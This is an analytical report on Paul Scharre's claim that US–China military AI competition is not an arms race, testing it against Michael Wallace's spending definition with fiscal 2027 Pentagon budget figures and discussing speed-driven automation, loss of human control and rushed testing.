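# Paul Scharre and CNAS on Whether Military AI Competition Is an Arms Race

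## Who Paul Scharre is and what the dispute is about

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst who argues that countries are competing over military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), and that this competition is risky but not an arms race. He set out the argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article for the *Texas National Security Review*. He advises governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because those that believe they are in one may cut short the testing of new systems to field them first.

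### Scharre and CNAS

Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan. He told TIME that his interest in military robots began in Iraq in 2007, when his unit came across a roadside bomb and the disposal team sent a small robot to defuse it instead of the technician in a bomb suit he had expected. He later worked as a civilian policy analyst at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre notes in his first book, *Army of None* (2018), that the policy does not ban such weapons.

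He left the Pentagon in 2013 and joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that he describes as independent and bipartisan. There he ran a project on the ethics of autonomous weapons, headed the technology programme, became director of studies and, by December 2025, was executive vice president. CNAS researchers work on defence planning, China, Russia, sanctions and emerging technology, and write largely for US security policymakers. The staff includes former policymakers such as Robert O. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whose remarks on automated warfare Scharre often quotes.

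Scharre therefore writes as an insider who wants the United States to adopt military AI while shaping how the competition proceeds. Even so, he told TIME that only a minority of national-security specialists worry about AI accidents as much as he does, and that specialists tend to put staying ahead of rivals first. The author's note to the 2021 article lists two funders for part of the work: Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also supports research on the risks of advanced AI, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. Scharre adapted portions of the article from his doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons and stability.

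### What the terms mean

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Scharre's standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys one when it finds it. A Predator drone does not qualify, because a human pilots it from the ground and decides when to fire. Defensive systems on ships and bases lie in between. The US Navy's Aegis system, for example, has a mode in which it fires on incoming missiles by itself while the crew watches and can stop it. In 2018, Scharre counted more than thirty countries with similar supervised defences. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said militaries are automating the steps of finding and striking targets one at a time, much as cars acquired automatic braking, lane keeping and parking.

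Governments define autonomous weapons differently. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines with a human level of situational understanding and called everything short of that "automated". This definition let Britain tell a United Nations meeting in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist and might never exist, while leaving it free to build weapons that search for and attack targets on their own. Anyone who asks whether states are racing to build autonomous weapons therefore has to decide first which weapons count as autonomous.

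Scharre's first objection to the phrase "AI arms race" is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon like a missile or a tank. People use general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks, across most of an economy. An army can use AI to choose targets, but also to manage supplies, defend its computers or evacuate the wounded. This makes military AI hard to count in the way that analysts count warships. Although Scharre denies that there is an arms race, he accepts that countries may well be in a technology race to adopt AI across their industries, and he expects the larger long-term advantages to come from civilian uses.

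Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. *Army of None* contrasts it with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo played go better than any human but could not play a different game, drive a car or make a cup of coffee. A contest to build AGI first would be different from one over drones or missiles, although writers on AI often call both a "race".

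### Who speaks of an AI arms race

People who want opposite things have used the phrase "arms race." In July 2015 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter against autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed it by then. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) wrote that the question for humanity was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. They reasoned that if any major military power pushed ahead, the others would almost certainly follow. They argued that every significant power could mass-produce autonomous weapons because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare materials, and that the weapons would then reach the black market,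 terrorists and dictators. The signatories believed governments could still prevent the arms race, and they wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, used the phrase "arms race" to ask for more military AI. "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it," he told a Washington conference in April 2018, according to the defence technology news site C4ISRNET (2018). He added that America's adversaries understood the possible uses of machine learning and that it was time the United States did too. C4ISRNET ran a headline to the effect that the United States was not part of the race, while the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, ran one to the effect that a Pentagon official thought America must join one. The second headline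 is closer to Griffin's purpose, since he was arguing for more effort on both offensive and defensive weapons.

Will Roper, the Air Force's chief acquisition officer, also wrote of a "digital arms race with China" in an October 2020 opinion piece for WIRED. He urged the United States to work more urgently, though also "safely and effectively". Scharre quotes the open letter, Griffin and Roper at the start of his 2021 article as evidence that both critics and supporters of military AI had made "arms race" a catchphrase.

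By 2026 the phrase "AI arms race" had entered official strategy. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's name for itself since late 2025, issued an AI strategy memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. The words "In the AI arms race" open a passage on designing systems whose components the military can replace quickly. Elsewhere Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He ordered officials to get the newest commercial AI models into military use within 30 days of their public release. He also told them to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what people intend. This is nearly the opposite of what Scharre advises.

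The memorandum differs from the 2015 letter in subject as well as attitude. The letter was about machines that choose whom to kill. Hegseth's seven leading projects include a programme to discover new ways of fighting with AI, but also one to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models and another to automate office work. A person could oppose the race that Russell and Walsh feared and still accept much of what Hegseth ordered.

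### Scharre's position from 2018 onward

*Army of None* surveys autonomous weapons and the arguments about them. Scharre visits laboratories where engineers fly drone swarms, explains how machine-learning systems fail, and covers the law, the ethics and the history of attempts to ban weapons. Much of the book's case for human judgment rests on two stories in the introduction. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of five incoming American missiles, doubted it, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. In 2004 Scharre's own sniper team in Afghanistan watched a girl of five or six scout their position for the Taliban. The laws of war would have permitted them to shoot her, but none of them considered it. Scharre doubts that a machine would have made the right decision in either case. Michael Klare (2018), reviewing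 the book for the Arms Control Association, summarized its conclusion as a case for keeping humans in place as a "fail-safe".

The book also has a section headed "An Arms Race in Autonomous Weapons?", where Scharre answers with a qualified no. If a race is under way, he writes, "it is a strange kind of race". He looked at British, American, South Korean and Russian programmes and found that, in every case but the Harpy, countries were still keeping humans involved in decisions to attack. When developers of a South Korean sentry gun and a British combat drone suggested that full autonomy was a future option, higher authorities quickly disowned the idea. Many governments seemed unsure whether they wanted such weapons and were keeping the option open. Scharre thought it "unnecessarily alarmist" to declare that a race had begun, but added that "we could very well be at the starting blocks".

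He had two reasons for the second half of that verdict. The first was that only software separates a remotely controlled armed robot from an autonomous one, and the software is easy to obtain. The second, which is also the open letter's argument, was that a single country that went ahead might set off a cascade. Klare picked out a related passage in which Scharre observes that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seems to be the assumption that others might, and that this could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Scharre also acknowledged a gap in the evidence. Britain and the United States published a good deal about their programmes, but Russia had no public policy on autonomous weapons, so a survey of what governments disclosed could miss a race among those that disclosed little.

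In the 2021 article, as in the book, Scharre denies that an arms race is under way and warns that fear of rivals could drive states to act badly. But where the book examines which autonomous weapons countries are building, the article examines spending on military AI as a whole. It uses a 1979 definition of an arms race by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending. Scharre also replaces the book's "starting blocks" with a flatter statement, "There is no AI arms race," although he limits the spending claim to the time of writing.

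A test based on spending could miss a buildup of autonomous weapons that the test in *Army of None* would detect. The signatories of the 2015 letter feared these weapons because they would be cheap. If the signatories were right, several countries could fill their arsenals with such weapons without a large increase in military budgets.

Scharre himself uses the term "arms race" more loosely than his thesis allows. One chapter of the book is subtitled "An Arms Race in Speed", his phrase for rivals automating more and more of their military decisions to avoid being slower than each other. He used the phrase again with 80,000 Hours. In the 2021 article, he concedes that this rivalry is an arms race only in a broader, biological sense, as when predators and prey evolve against each other. His 2019 essay *Killer Apps* is subtitled "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", but near the beginning he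 attributes the arms-race narrative to a mistaken view of the risks.

His second book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), on power in the age of AI, warns that the United States could lose its military lead to China by moving too slowly. Around the same time he told TIME that a lack of regulation or treaties could lead to a dangerous arms race, treating the race as a future possibility. In a conversation for the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, he and his interviewer cautioned against applying the arms-race analogy to AI. By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, he had a name for what he thought was happening instead. Rodriguez, the interviewer, summarised his view as an "adoption competition", a contest over which country's institutions can put AI to good use rather than which country spends the most.

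### Race language at CNAS

CNAS does not require its authors to use Scharre's terminology. In December 2025 it listed a podcast interview with him by the news site Defense One under the title *Defense One Radio, Ep. 200: Paul Scharre Explains the Global AI Arms Race* (2025). The title is Defense One's and is weak evidence of what Scharre thinks, but CNAS repeated it without comment.

Commentaries by CNAS authors vary more widely. *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), published three years before Scharre's article, questioned whether "arms race" was an adequate description but granted that the United States, China and Russia were plainly in military competition. Another is titled *Putin and Musk are right: Whoever masters AI will run the world*. Russian President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Scharre opens *Killer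 Apps* with that remark as an example of the thinking he wants to correct.

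## Does military AI competition meet the definition of an arms race?

Scharre's claim that there is no AI arms race depends on Michael Wallace's 1979 definition and on an estimate that AI took up less than 1 percent of the US military budget in 2020. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for far more money, both for AI and in total. If Congress granted the whole request, US military spending would grow several times faster than Wallace's threshold for an arms race. By early December Congress had granted almost none of the increase.

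### The argument of 2021

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre starts from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. He cites Heather Roff, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2019 that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Roff objects to how the framing describes what countries are competing over, so a rise in military budgets would not by itself refute her objection.

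The premise shows less than it may seem to. Steel and steam engines were not weapons either, but Britain and Germany raced to build battleships out of them before the First World War. "AI arms race" could be a bad name for a real arms race in drones and missiles that use AI. Scharre accepts that militaries are putting AI into weapons, and so he turns to a definition of an arms race that he can test. Wallace set three conditions:

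- The rivals have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent and sometimes as high as 20 to 25 percent.
- The rivalry causes the growth, and domestic forces unrelated to the rivalry do not.

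Under this definition, a state can modernise its forces with a particular rival in mind without being in an arms race. Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the first condition, but he rejects the label because they do not meet the second. Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, had identified $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's budget for fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a total of more than $700 billion. Scharre calls such estimates crude, but considers the sum "nowhere near large enough" for an arms race. Private companies invest much more, though mostly not in weapons.

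Scharre repeated the argument to 80,000 Hours in October 2025, saying the competition is "clearly not an arms race" in the precise academic sense. He now put AI at about 1 percent of the defence budget, again based on Bloomberg's work, and added that the Pentagon itself had no good figure. He said defence leaders might call AI their first priority, but their budgets showed that the F-35 fighter came first.

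### From a share to a growth rate

Scharre's figure doesn't show whether a country meets Wallace's test, because the test concerns how fast total military spending grows, while the figure is the share of that spending that went to AI in a single year. A country that spent 0.7 percent of its military budget on AI while the whole budget grew by 20 percent might be in an arms race, but AI would hardly matter in that race. If a country instead doubled its AI spending every year within a flat budget, it would never come near Wallace's threshold. Scharre's article gives no growth rate for American or Chinese military spending, or for the AI part of either.

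AI's share of the budget is still relevant because it limits how much AI can add to the budget's growth. That contribution equals the share multiplied by the growth rate of AI spending. If AI is 0.7 percent of a $700 billion budget and spending on it doubles in a year, it adds 0.7 percentage points to the budget's growth. To lift that growth from 5 percent to 10 percent, AI spending would have to rise by $35 billion in one year, from $5 billion to $40 billion.

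With this step added, Scharre's figure supports the conclusion that AI was not driving an arms race in 2020. It does not rule out a broader arms race between the United States and China, since testing for one would require the growth rates of both countries' total military spending. The argument also works only while AI's share of that spending stays small.

### The 2027 request

The Pentagon presented its fiscal 2027 budget request on 21 April 2026. The total was $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The budget-tracking site Federal Budget IQ lists $1.058 trillion for 2026 and $1.504 trillion for 2027. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and Wallace's thresholds are for real growth, but with inflation of 3 percent the real increase would still be about 38 percent.

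The most striking item was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a small office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. On a base of $1.058 trillion, that $54.4 billion increase accounts for about 5 of the 42 percentage points of growth in the total, or roughly an eighth. That is far more than AI could have added in 2020, but the remaining 37 points have other explanations.

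Not all of the DAWG's money is for AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides $53.6 billion of it as follows:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying drones and signalling demand to industry | 16.9 |
| Defending against other countries' drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying autonomous systems in contested areas | 13.5 |
| Software and controls that let autonomous systems work together | 4.5 |
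| Personnel, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 |

Only the $4.5 billion for software is clearly spending on autonomy in Scharre's sense, since a human pilot can fly many of the drones. Some of the increase may also come from a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the request consolidates "all unmanned efforts", from procurement to training, for the first time, and that the group would have up to five years to spend the money. If the group spread the money evenly over five years, it would spend about $11 billion a year, which would add 1 percentage point to the growth of actual spending in the first year and nothing after that.

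On the other hand, much of the Pentagon's AI money is outside the DAWG. The same overview includes $46 billion for government-owned AI computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a classified programme called AI-Enabled Deterrence and $500 million for the leading projects in Hegseth's AI strategy. Together with the $4.5 billion for autonomy software, these come to $53.4 billion, or 3.7 percent of the $1.45 trillion that the Pentagon requested for itself. Adding the rest of the drone money brings the total to $102.5 billion, or about 7 percent.

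The comparison with 2020 is loose, because Bloomberg counted only research and development then. Even so, AI's share under the request would be between five and ten times the 0.7 percent Scharre relied on. If the whole $102.5 billion were new money, it would add just under 10 percentage points to the growth of the total, which is close to Wallace's threshold by itself. Some of it must fund work already under way, so the true contribution would be lower, but military AI spending could no longer be dismissed as too small to matter.

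The infrastructure spending is also relevant to Scharre's first premise. Nearly half of the $102.5 billion would buy computing capacity, which the Pentagon could use to plan maintenance as well as to select targets. As the AI budget grows, a smaller share of it may go to weapons.

Scharre last commented clearly on the "arms race" label in the 80,000 Hours interview, about six months before this report was requested. He left room to change his mind in his 2021 article, writing that AI spending was too small to count as an arms race "at least at present".

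### What Congress had approved by December 2026

The Pentagon had put nearly all of this money in a separate bill. Its request combined a regular budget of about $1.15 trillion with $350 billion that Congress would pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reported that only $1 billion of the DAWG's money was in the regular budget. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said officials had used reconciliation partly for one-time increases and for technology that changes quickly. Breaking Defense concluded that the 2027 surge might last only one year.

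In August, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) found that three of the four congressional defence committees had kept close to the regular request and that none had taken up the $350 billion sought through reconciliation. A month later, Breaking Defense (2026) reported no progress on the reconciliation bill. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reports that in November the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and the final total would probably be nearer $1 trillion.

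The regular budget was also unfinished. Congress passed a stopgap measure that froze Pentagon spending levels until 11 December (Hadley 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). At the end of November, Trapnell (2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*) described another stopgap as the most likely next step. Stopgaps keep most funding at existing levels and exclude new programmes by default, so the White House asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes, including missiles, submarines and counter-drone systems (Rosenberg 2026, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*). On 3 December, the budget analyst Todd Harrison put the chance that Congress would approve even the $1.15 trillion at "zero" (Rosenberg and Rainey 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

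The outcome makes a large difference to Wallace's test:

| Outcome for fiscal 2027 | Total | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The full request | $1.504 trillion | +42% |
| The request without reconciliation | $1.154 trillion | +9% |
| The House committee's bills | $1.14 trillion | +8% |
| The senator's forecast | about $1 trillion | −5% |

Only the full request would be an increase of more than 10 percent. After inflation of 3 percent, growth of 8 or 9 percent would be 5 or 6 percent, at or just above the top of Wallace's normal range. These percentages depend on the base, however. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the 2026 request relied on one-time reconciliation money for any growth above inflation. Excluding such money from the 2026 base makes the base smaller and growth in the regular budget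 faster.

To make the growth last, the Senate committee also moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money into the regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. A permanent rise would be better evidence of an arms race than a single surge, because in the classic arms races each side kept raising its spending in response to the other. The committee called its bill the largest annual investment of its kind in US history after adjusting for inflation, but also put it at 3.22 percent of national output, well below the Cold War average.

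### China's spending and the role of rivalry

An arms race needs at least two participants, so even a 42 percent increase in US military spending would meet Wallace's second condition for only one of them. China announced military budget increases of 7.2 percent each year from 2023 to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. A similar rise in 2026 would also fall short.

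Outside analysts think China spends considerably more than it announces, but a higher level of spending does not imply faster growth. If hidden spending grows at the same rate as the official budget, the total grows at that rate too. Suppose hidden spending is half the size of the official budget, which grows by 7.2 percent a year. Hidden spending would have to grow by almost 16 percent a year for total spending to grow by 10 percent. It could be growing that fast, but the common observation that China understates its budget is not evidence that it is.

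The cause of the growth is harder to establish. The Senate committee cited the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify its bill, and the Pentagon described its leading AI projects as a way to stay ahead of adversaries. Scharre thinks Washington and Beijing are reacting to each other to some extent. He told 80,000 Hours that China's nuclear build-up is probably in part a response to American drones, satellites and other technology. He spoke of arms race dynamics in that case, which suggests that he objects to the term for AI but not for US–Chinese competition as a whole.

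But much of the 2027 request has little to do with competition between comparable powers. It includes $36 billion mainly for housing and facilities, and $113 billion for the defence industry, which the Pentagon links to the president's plans to revive American manufacturing. Some of the missile money replaces interceptors that US forces had already fired. The administration also sought a separate $67 billion connected with the Iran war, according to Brookings' *The FY 2027 defense budget* (2026). Linda Bilmes, a budget specialist at Harvard, said the $1.5 trillion figure "didn't have any grounding in actual military need", as Rosenberg and Rainey reported. If she is right, domestic politics explains at least part of the total, and Wallace's third condition excludes such growth.

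Drone spending also has mixed causes. Task & Purpose connected the American effort to Ukrainian and Israeli drone attacks and to Iran's use of cheap drones against expensive radars. US Southern Command expected to use the DAWG's resources against drug traffickers. An army may copy what has worked in other countries' wars without responding to its main rival's purchases.

On the evidence available in early December 2026, the United States and China were not in an arms race by Wallace's definition. They arguably met the condition of comparability. Rivalry was one of several causes of the growth in American spending. Neither country's spending had demonstrably grown by more than 10 percent. For American spending to grow by 10 percent after 3 percent inflation, Congress would have to approve about $1.2 trillion, the full regular request plus about $45 billion.

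### Other definitions and measures

Scharre acknowledges that other scholars, including Colin Gray and Paul Diehl, use a different threshold from Wallace's or none at all. He replies that rapid growth in military spending or forces above normal levels is a common criterion in this literature. This is a fair defence against calling any competition an arms race, but it is weaker against someone who would set the threshold at 7 percent, because China's announced growth would then qualify and the outcome would depend on the American figure.

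Gray's 1971 definition causes Scharre more difficulty. It requires adversaries to be rapidly increasing or improving their armaments and shaping their forces with each other in mind. A country can improve its weapons without spending much more on them, so someone who adopted this definition could reasonably describe American and Chinese work on military AI as an arms race already. But the term would then also cover a good deal of ordinary modernisation, which Scharre wants to keep separate. Much of his disagreement with people who use the label is therefore about which definition to adopt.

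Software makes that choice matter more. A battleship's cost was a rough guide to its power, and each new ship cost about as much as the last. A program that lets drones find their own targets may be expensive to write, but an army can copy it onto ten thousand drones for almost nothing. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that each drone in Ukraine generally needs its own operator, and that autonomy would let one person launch a hundred. This adds to the worry that a spending test would miss a build-up of cheap autonomous weapons.

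Scharre's interview also contains a partial answer. Armies still have to manufacture drones, move them to the front and repair them, and budgets would show those costs. He expected only isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years. If that forecast is right, spending is still a usable measure for now, though it will become less useful as more of an army's strength comes from software.

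Secrecy is less of a problem for the American figures than for China's. The details of AI-Enabled Deterrence and some details of the drone programme are classified, but the sums are included in a public total, and Wallace measured the growth of that total. Secret AI programmes could therefore make Scharre's 0.7 percent too low without affecting the growth rate. China's total is itself in doubt, so secrecy could hide the kind of acceleration that would count as evidence of an arms race.

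Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, observed that Hegseth takes the race for granted in his AI strategy as the setting for decisions about what to buy, and never argues that there is one. This language shows that American leaders are organising their forces with a rival in mind, which is part of what Gray meant by an arms race, though it is not evidence of how fast either country's spending is growing.

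## The dangers Scharre sees in military AI competition

Scharre thinks military AI competition is dangerous whether or not budgets grow fast enough to meet Wallace's test. He fears that rivals will automate combat decisions until people can no longer control a war, and that they will field AI systems before testing them properly. Neither danger requires much money, because an army can hand more decisions to software it already owns, and skipping tests saves money.

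### The security dilemma

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre describes military AI competition as a security dilemma rather than an arms race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond. He takes his definition from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 that many of the ways a state seeks security "decrease the security of others".

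Charles Glaser, another political scientist, pointed out that this definition does not explain why the effect is bad. A state may benefit when its rivals feel less secure, since they may be less inclined to attack it. The harm comes if the rivals respond by building up their own forces, which may leave the first state no safer than before, or less safe. Glaser argues that arming is sometimes sensible even if rivals will arm in response, but that restraint or arms control would sometimes serve a state better.

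Competition can leave both sides worse off because they spend heavily without gaining an advantage over each other, which is the usual complaint about arms races. But it can also make war worse. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly out of fear of French work on gas. It increased suffering on both sides without giving either much military advantage. He thinks AI could do similar damage, which military spending figures would not capture.

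The security dilemma explains the competition only to the extent that states automate because they fear each other. A government that wanted autonomous weapons for other reasons, such as a shortage of soldiers or a planned attack, would not slow down if its rivals showed restraint. Scharre does not estimate how much of the competition comes from fear.

### An arms race in speed

Scharre believes people and machines working together would currently make the best military decisions, but machines alone would be faster. If one military leaves more decisions to machines, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, even if they distrust the results. Robert Work raised this problem in 2016, while still at the Pentagon, when he asked what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

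Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he could imagine the kind of machine control now used in ships' missile defences spreading along an entire front. Thousands of drones would attack from several directions at once, and defenders would automate because human crews could not keep up. Commanders, like coaches on the sidelines, could change the general instructions but not step in as events unfolded. Both sides would have faster forces and less control over them, and might gain no advantage over each other.

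This loss of control matters most when leaders want to limit or end a war. A soldier can understand an order to defend himself without starting a war, but Scharre doubts that an AI system would grasp the consequences in the same way. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz write that militaries want autonomous drones partly because the drones can keep working without a radio link. But without a link, commanders cannot call the drones off after a ceasefire. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty because the news had not reached them.

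Scharre's main analogy is the stock market. Trading programs buy and sell within milliseconds, and their interactions can contribute to a "flash crash" like that of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too fast. No one has the authority over states at war that regulators have over traders, so any pause would have to come from the states themselves.

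Scharre also sees limits to the analogy. Missiles and aircraft take time to travel, so even a highly automated exchange of missiles might last several hours, and a ground invasion would take days or weeks. Only in cyberspace could a conflict unfold in minutes. He acknowledges that there are no real historical examples of accidental wars, and he doubts that a collision between drones would start one unless leaders were looking for an excuse. He worries instead that such incidents would make a crisis harder to back out of.

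Speed may not make up for bad judgment, although Work's question also rests on the assumption that it can. A trader who is a millisecond early may take the profit, but an army that quickly shoots at the wrong target may be worse off than if it had waited. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre recalls that the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. After the second incident, the military effectively took Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. The pressure to automate should therefore be strongest in tasks such as missile defence, where a slow decision is useless, and weaker where a wrong decision does more harm than a late one.

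Scharre accepts the term "arms race" here in a biological sense that comes from Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who wrote in 1979 of an "unstable runaway escalation" of adaptation and counter-adaptation among animals. Faster predators catch the slower prey, the survivors produce faster offspring, and after many generations both predators and prey run faster, but neither has gained on the other.

This concession makes "There is no AI arms race" a narrower statement than it sounds. It is still consistent with Scharre's claim about spending, since two armies could automate heavily on flat budgets. A race in the biological sense is close to what the signatories of the 2015 open letter feared, and Scharre agrees that one could happen. It is also hard to say when such a race has begun, because the biological sense has no threshold.

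### The battlefield singularity

Some Chinese military thinkers expect a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to direct it. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar". In *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS study with a preface by Scharre, Kania (2017) described this thinking and suggested that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) might be readier than the US military to take humans out of decisions. The NZ Herald reported that she acknowledged much of her research was speculative.

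Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the current and former Chinese officers he meets are sceptical of AI and want humans to supervise it, and that the Chinese system strongly favours control from the top. He worries more that the PLA would field unreliable systems because it feels behind or because Xi Jinping has ordered it to.

In the same interview he put anything like a battlefield singularity 30 or 40 years away, with small swarms in use after 15 to 20 years. He expects automation to come much sooner in cyberspace. His estimate is long mainly because he thinks militaries change slowly. The US Air Force, for example, has its drone crews wear flight suits and sit in mock cockpits, because being a pilot is central to the service's identity. The Army calls its drone crews "operators" and adopted automatic take-off and landing earlier. Faster progress in AI would not remove this obstacle, although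 a major war might.

People can lose control of decisions well before machines have formal authority to fire. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2021 that the rivalry in speed could extend to software that only advises commanders. During Operation Epic Fury in 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Scharre had written in March that as people hand AI more tasks, they will be unable to supervise everything it does and will have to trust it. Humans were "in the loop" in both Patriot incidents too, but they did not understand what the system was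 doing.

### A race to the bottom on safety

Scharre also fears a race to the bottom on safety, in which rivals cut back on testing to field new systems sooner. The Pentagon calls such checks test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). They are especially difficult for machine learning, because a system that performs well in familiar conditions can fail badly in new ones, and an enemy will try to create new ones. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that the Pentagon's TEVV was "nowhere close" to ensuring the safety of AI applications.

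Militaries have good reason to want weapons that work, but they tolerate accidents more than most organisations do. Scharre notes that accidents killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the forces.

His main example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four V-22s crashed during development, killing 30 service members. One known hazard was vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of this effect. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

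The F-35 fighter shows that a slow bureaucracy can still skip steps. The programme took 25 years from first concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon began production before the aircraft's first test flight. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top acquisition official, later called that decision "acquisition malpractice".

The two cases show that militaries sometimes skip tests when they are in a hurry, but Scharre does not show that a foreign rival caused the hurry in either programme. In the V-22's case, the pressure came from a funding deadline. Horowitz and Scharre offer wartime evidence that fear of a rival can cause such haste. Competition may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War, and in the Second, Germany diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters that did not mature until after the war. These examples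 are closer to what Scharre fears, but they come from countries already at war.

### Why the label could do harm

In *Killer Apps*, his 2019 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Scharre wrote that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that it will fall behind in AI. Leaders who believe their rivals are racing will expect them to cut corners, and may come to see their own tests as lost time. Their rivals then see them hurrying and reach the same conclusion. The belief could do this damage even if it was initially false, which is why Scharre advises against the phrase "arms race".

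This can work between countries only if rivals are listening. Gregory Allen, who visited China four times in the second half of 2018, found that they were. He reports in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that Chinese government organisations routinely translate and analyse American government and think-tank reports on AI. An influential Chinese government think tank had called on Beijing to avoid AI arms races, and officials told Allen they worried about misperception and unintended escalation. Allen told The Verge that one of them described a conflict that escalated by accident after the use of a drone (Vincent 2019).

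Allen also found that China was pursuing military AI aggressively. In 2018, an executive at a large Chinese defence company predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. In late 2025, Scharre was still expecting only isolated uses. Allen does not think such ambitions prove that the officials' worries were insincere, since countries have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. He saw more reason for suspicion in a Chinese position paper of April 2018, which supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless.

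Allen's findings fit a security dilemma, in which both sides can fear the competition and still continue it. They do not show that American talk of a race made China move faster, since China might have moved just as fast in response to American weapons alone.

### Scharre's remedies

In 2021 Scharre called better test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) the most important near-term step for US defence leaders. The United States can improve its testing without anyone else's agreement. It can also publish how it tests and spend visibly on testing, so that rivals have less reason to suspect it of cutting corners.

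Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that encouraging rivals to test better could make the rivals' weapons more effective. There is a precedent for accepting that risk. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the United States gave competitors its technology for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Sharing it was in America's interest, because a rogue Soviet commander with a usable bomb would have endangered Americans too.

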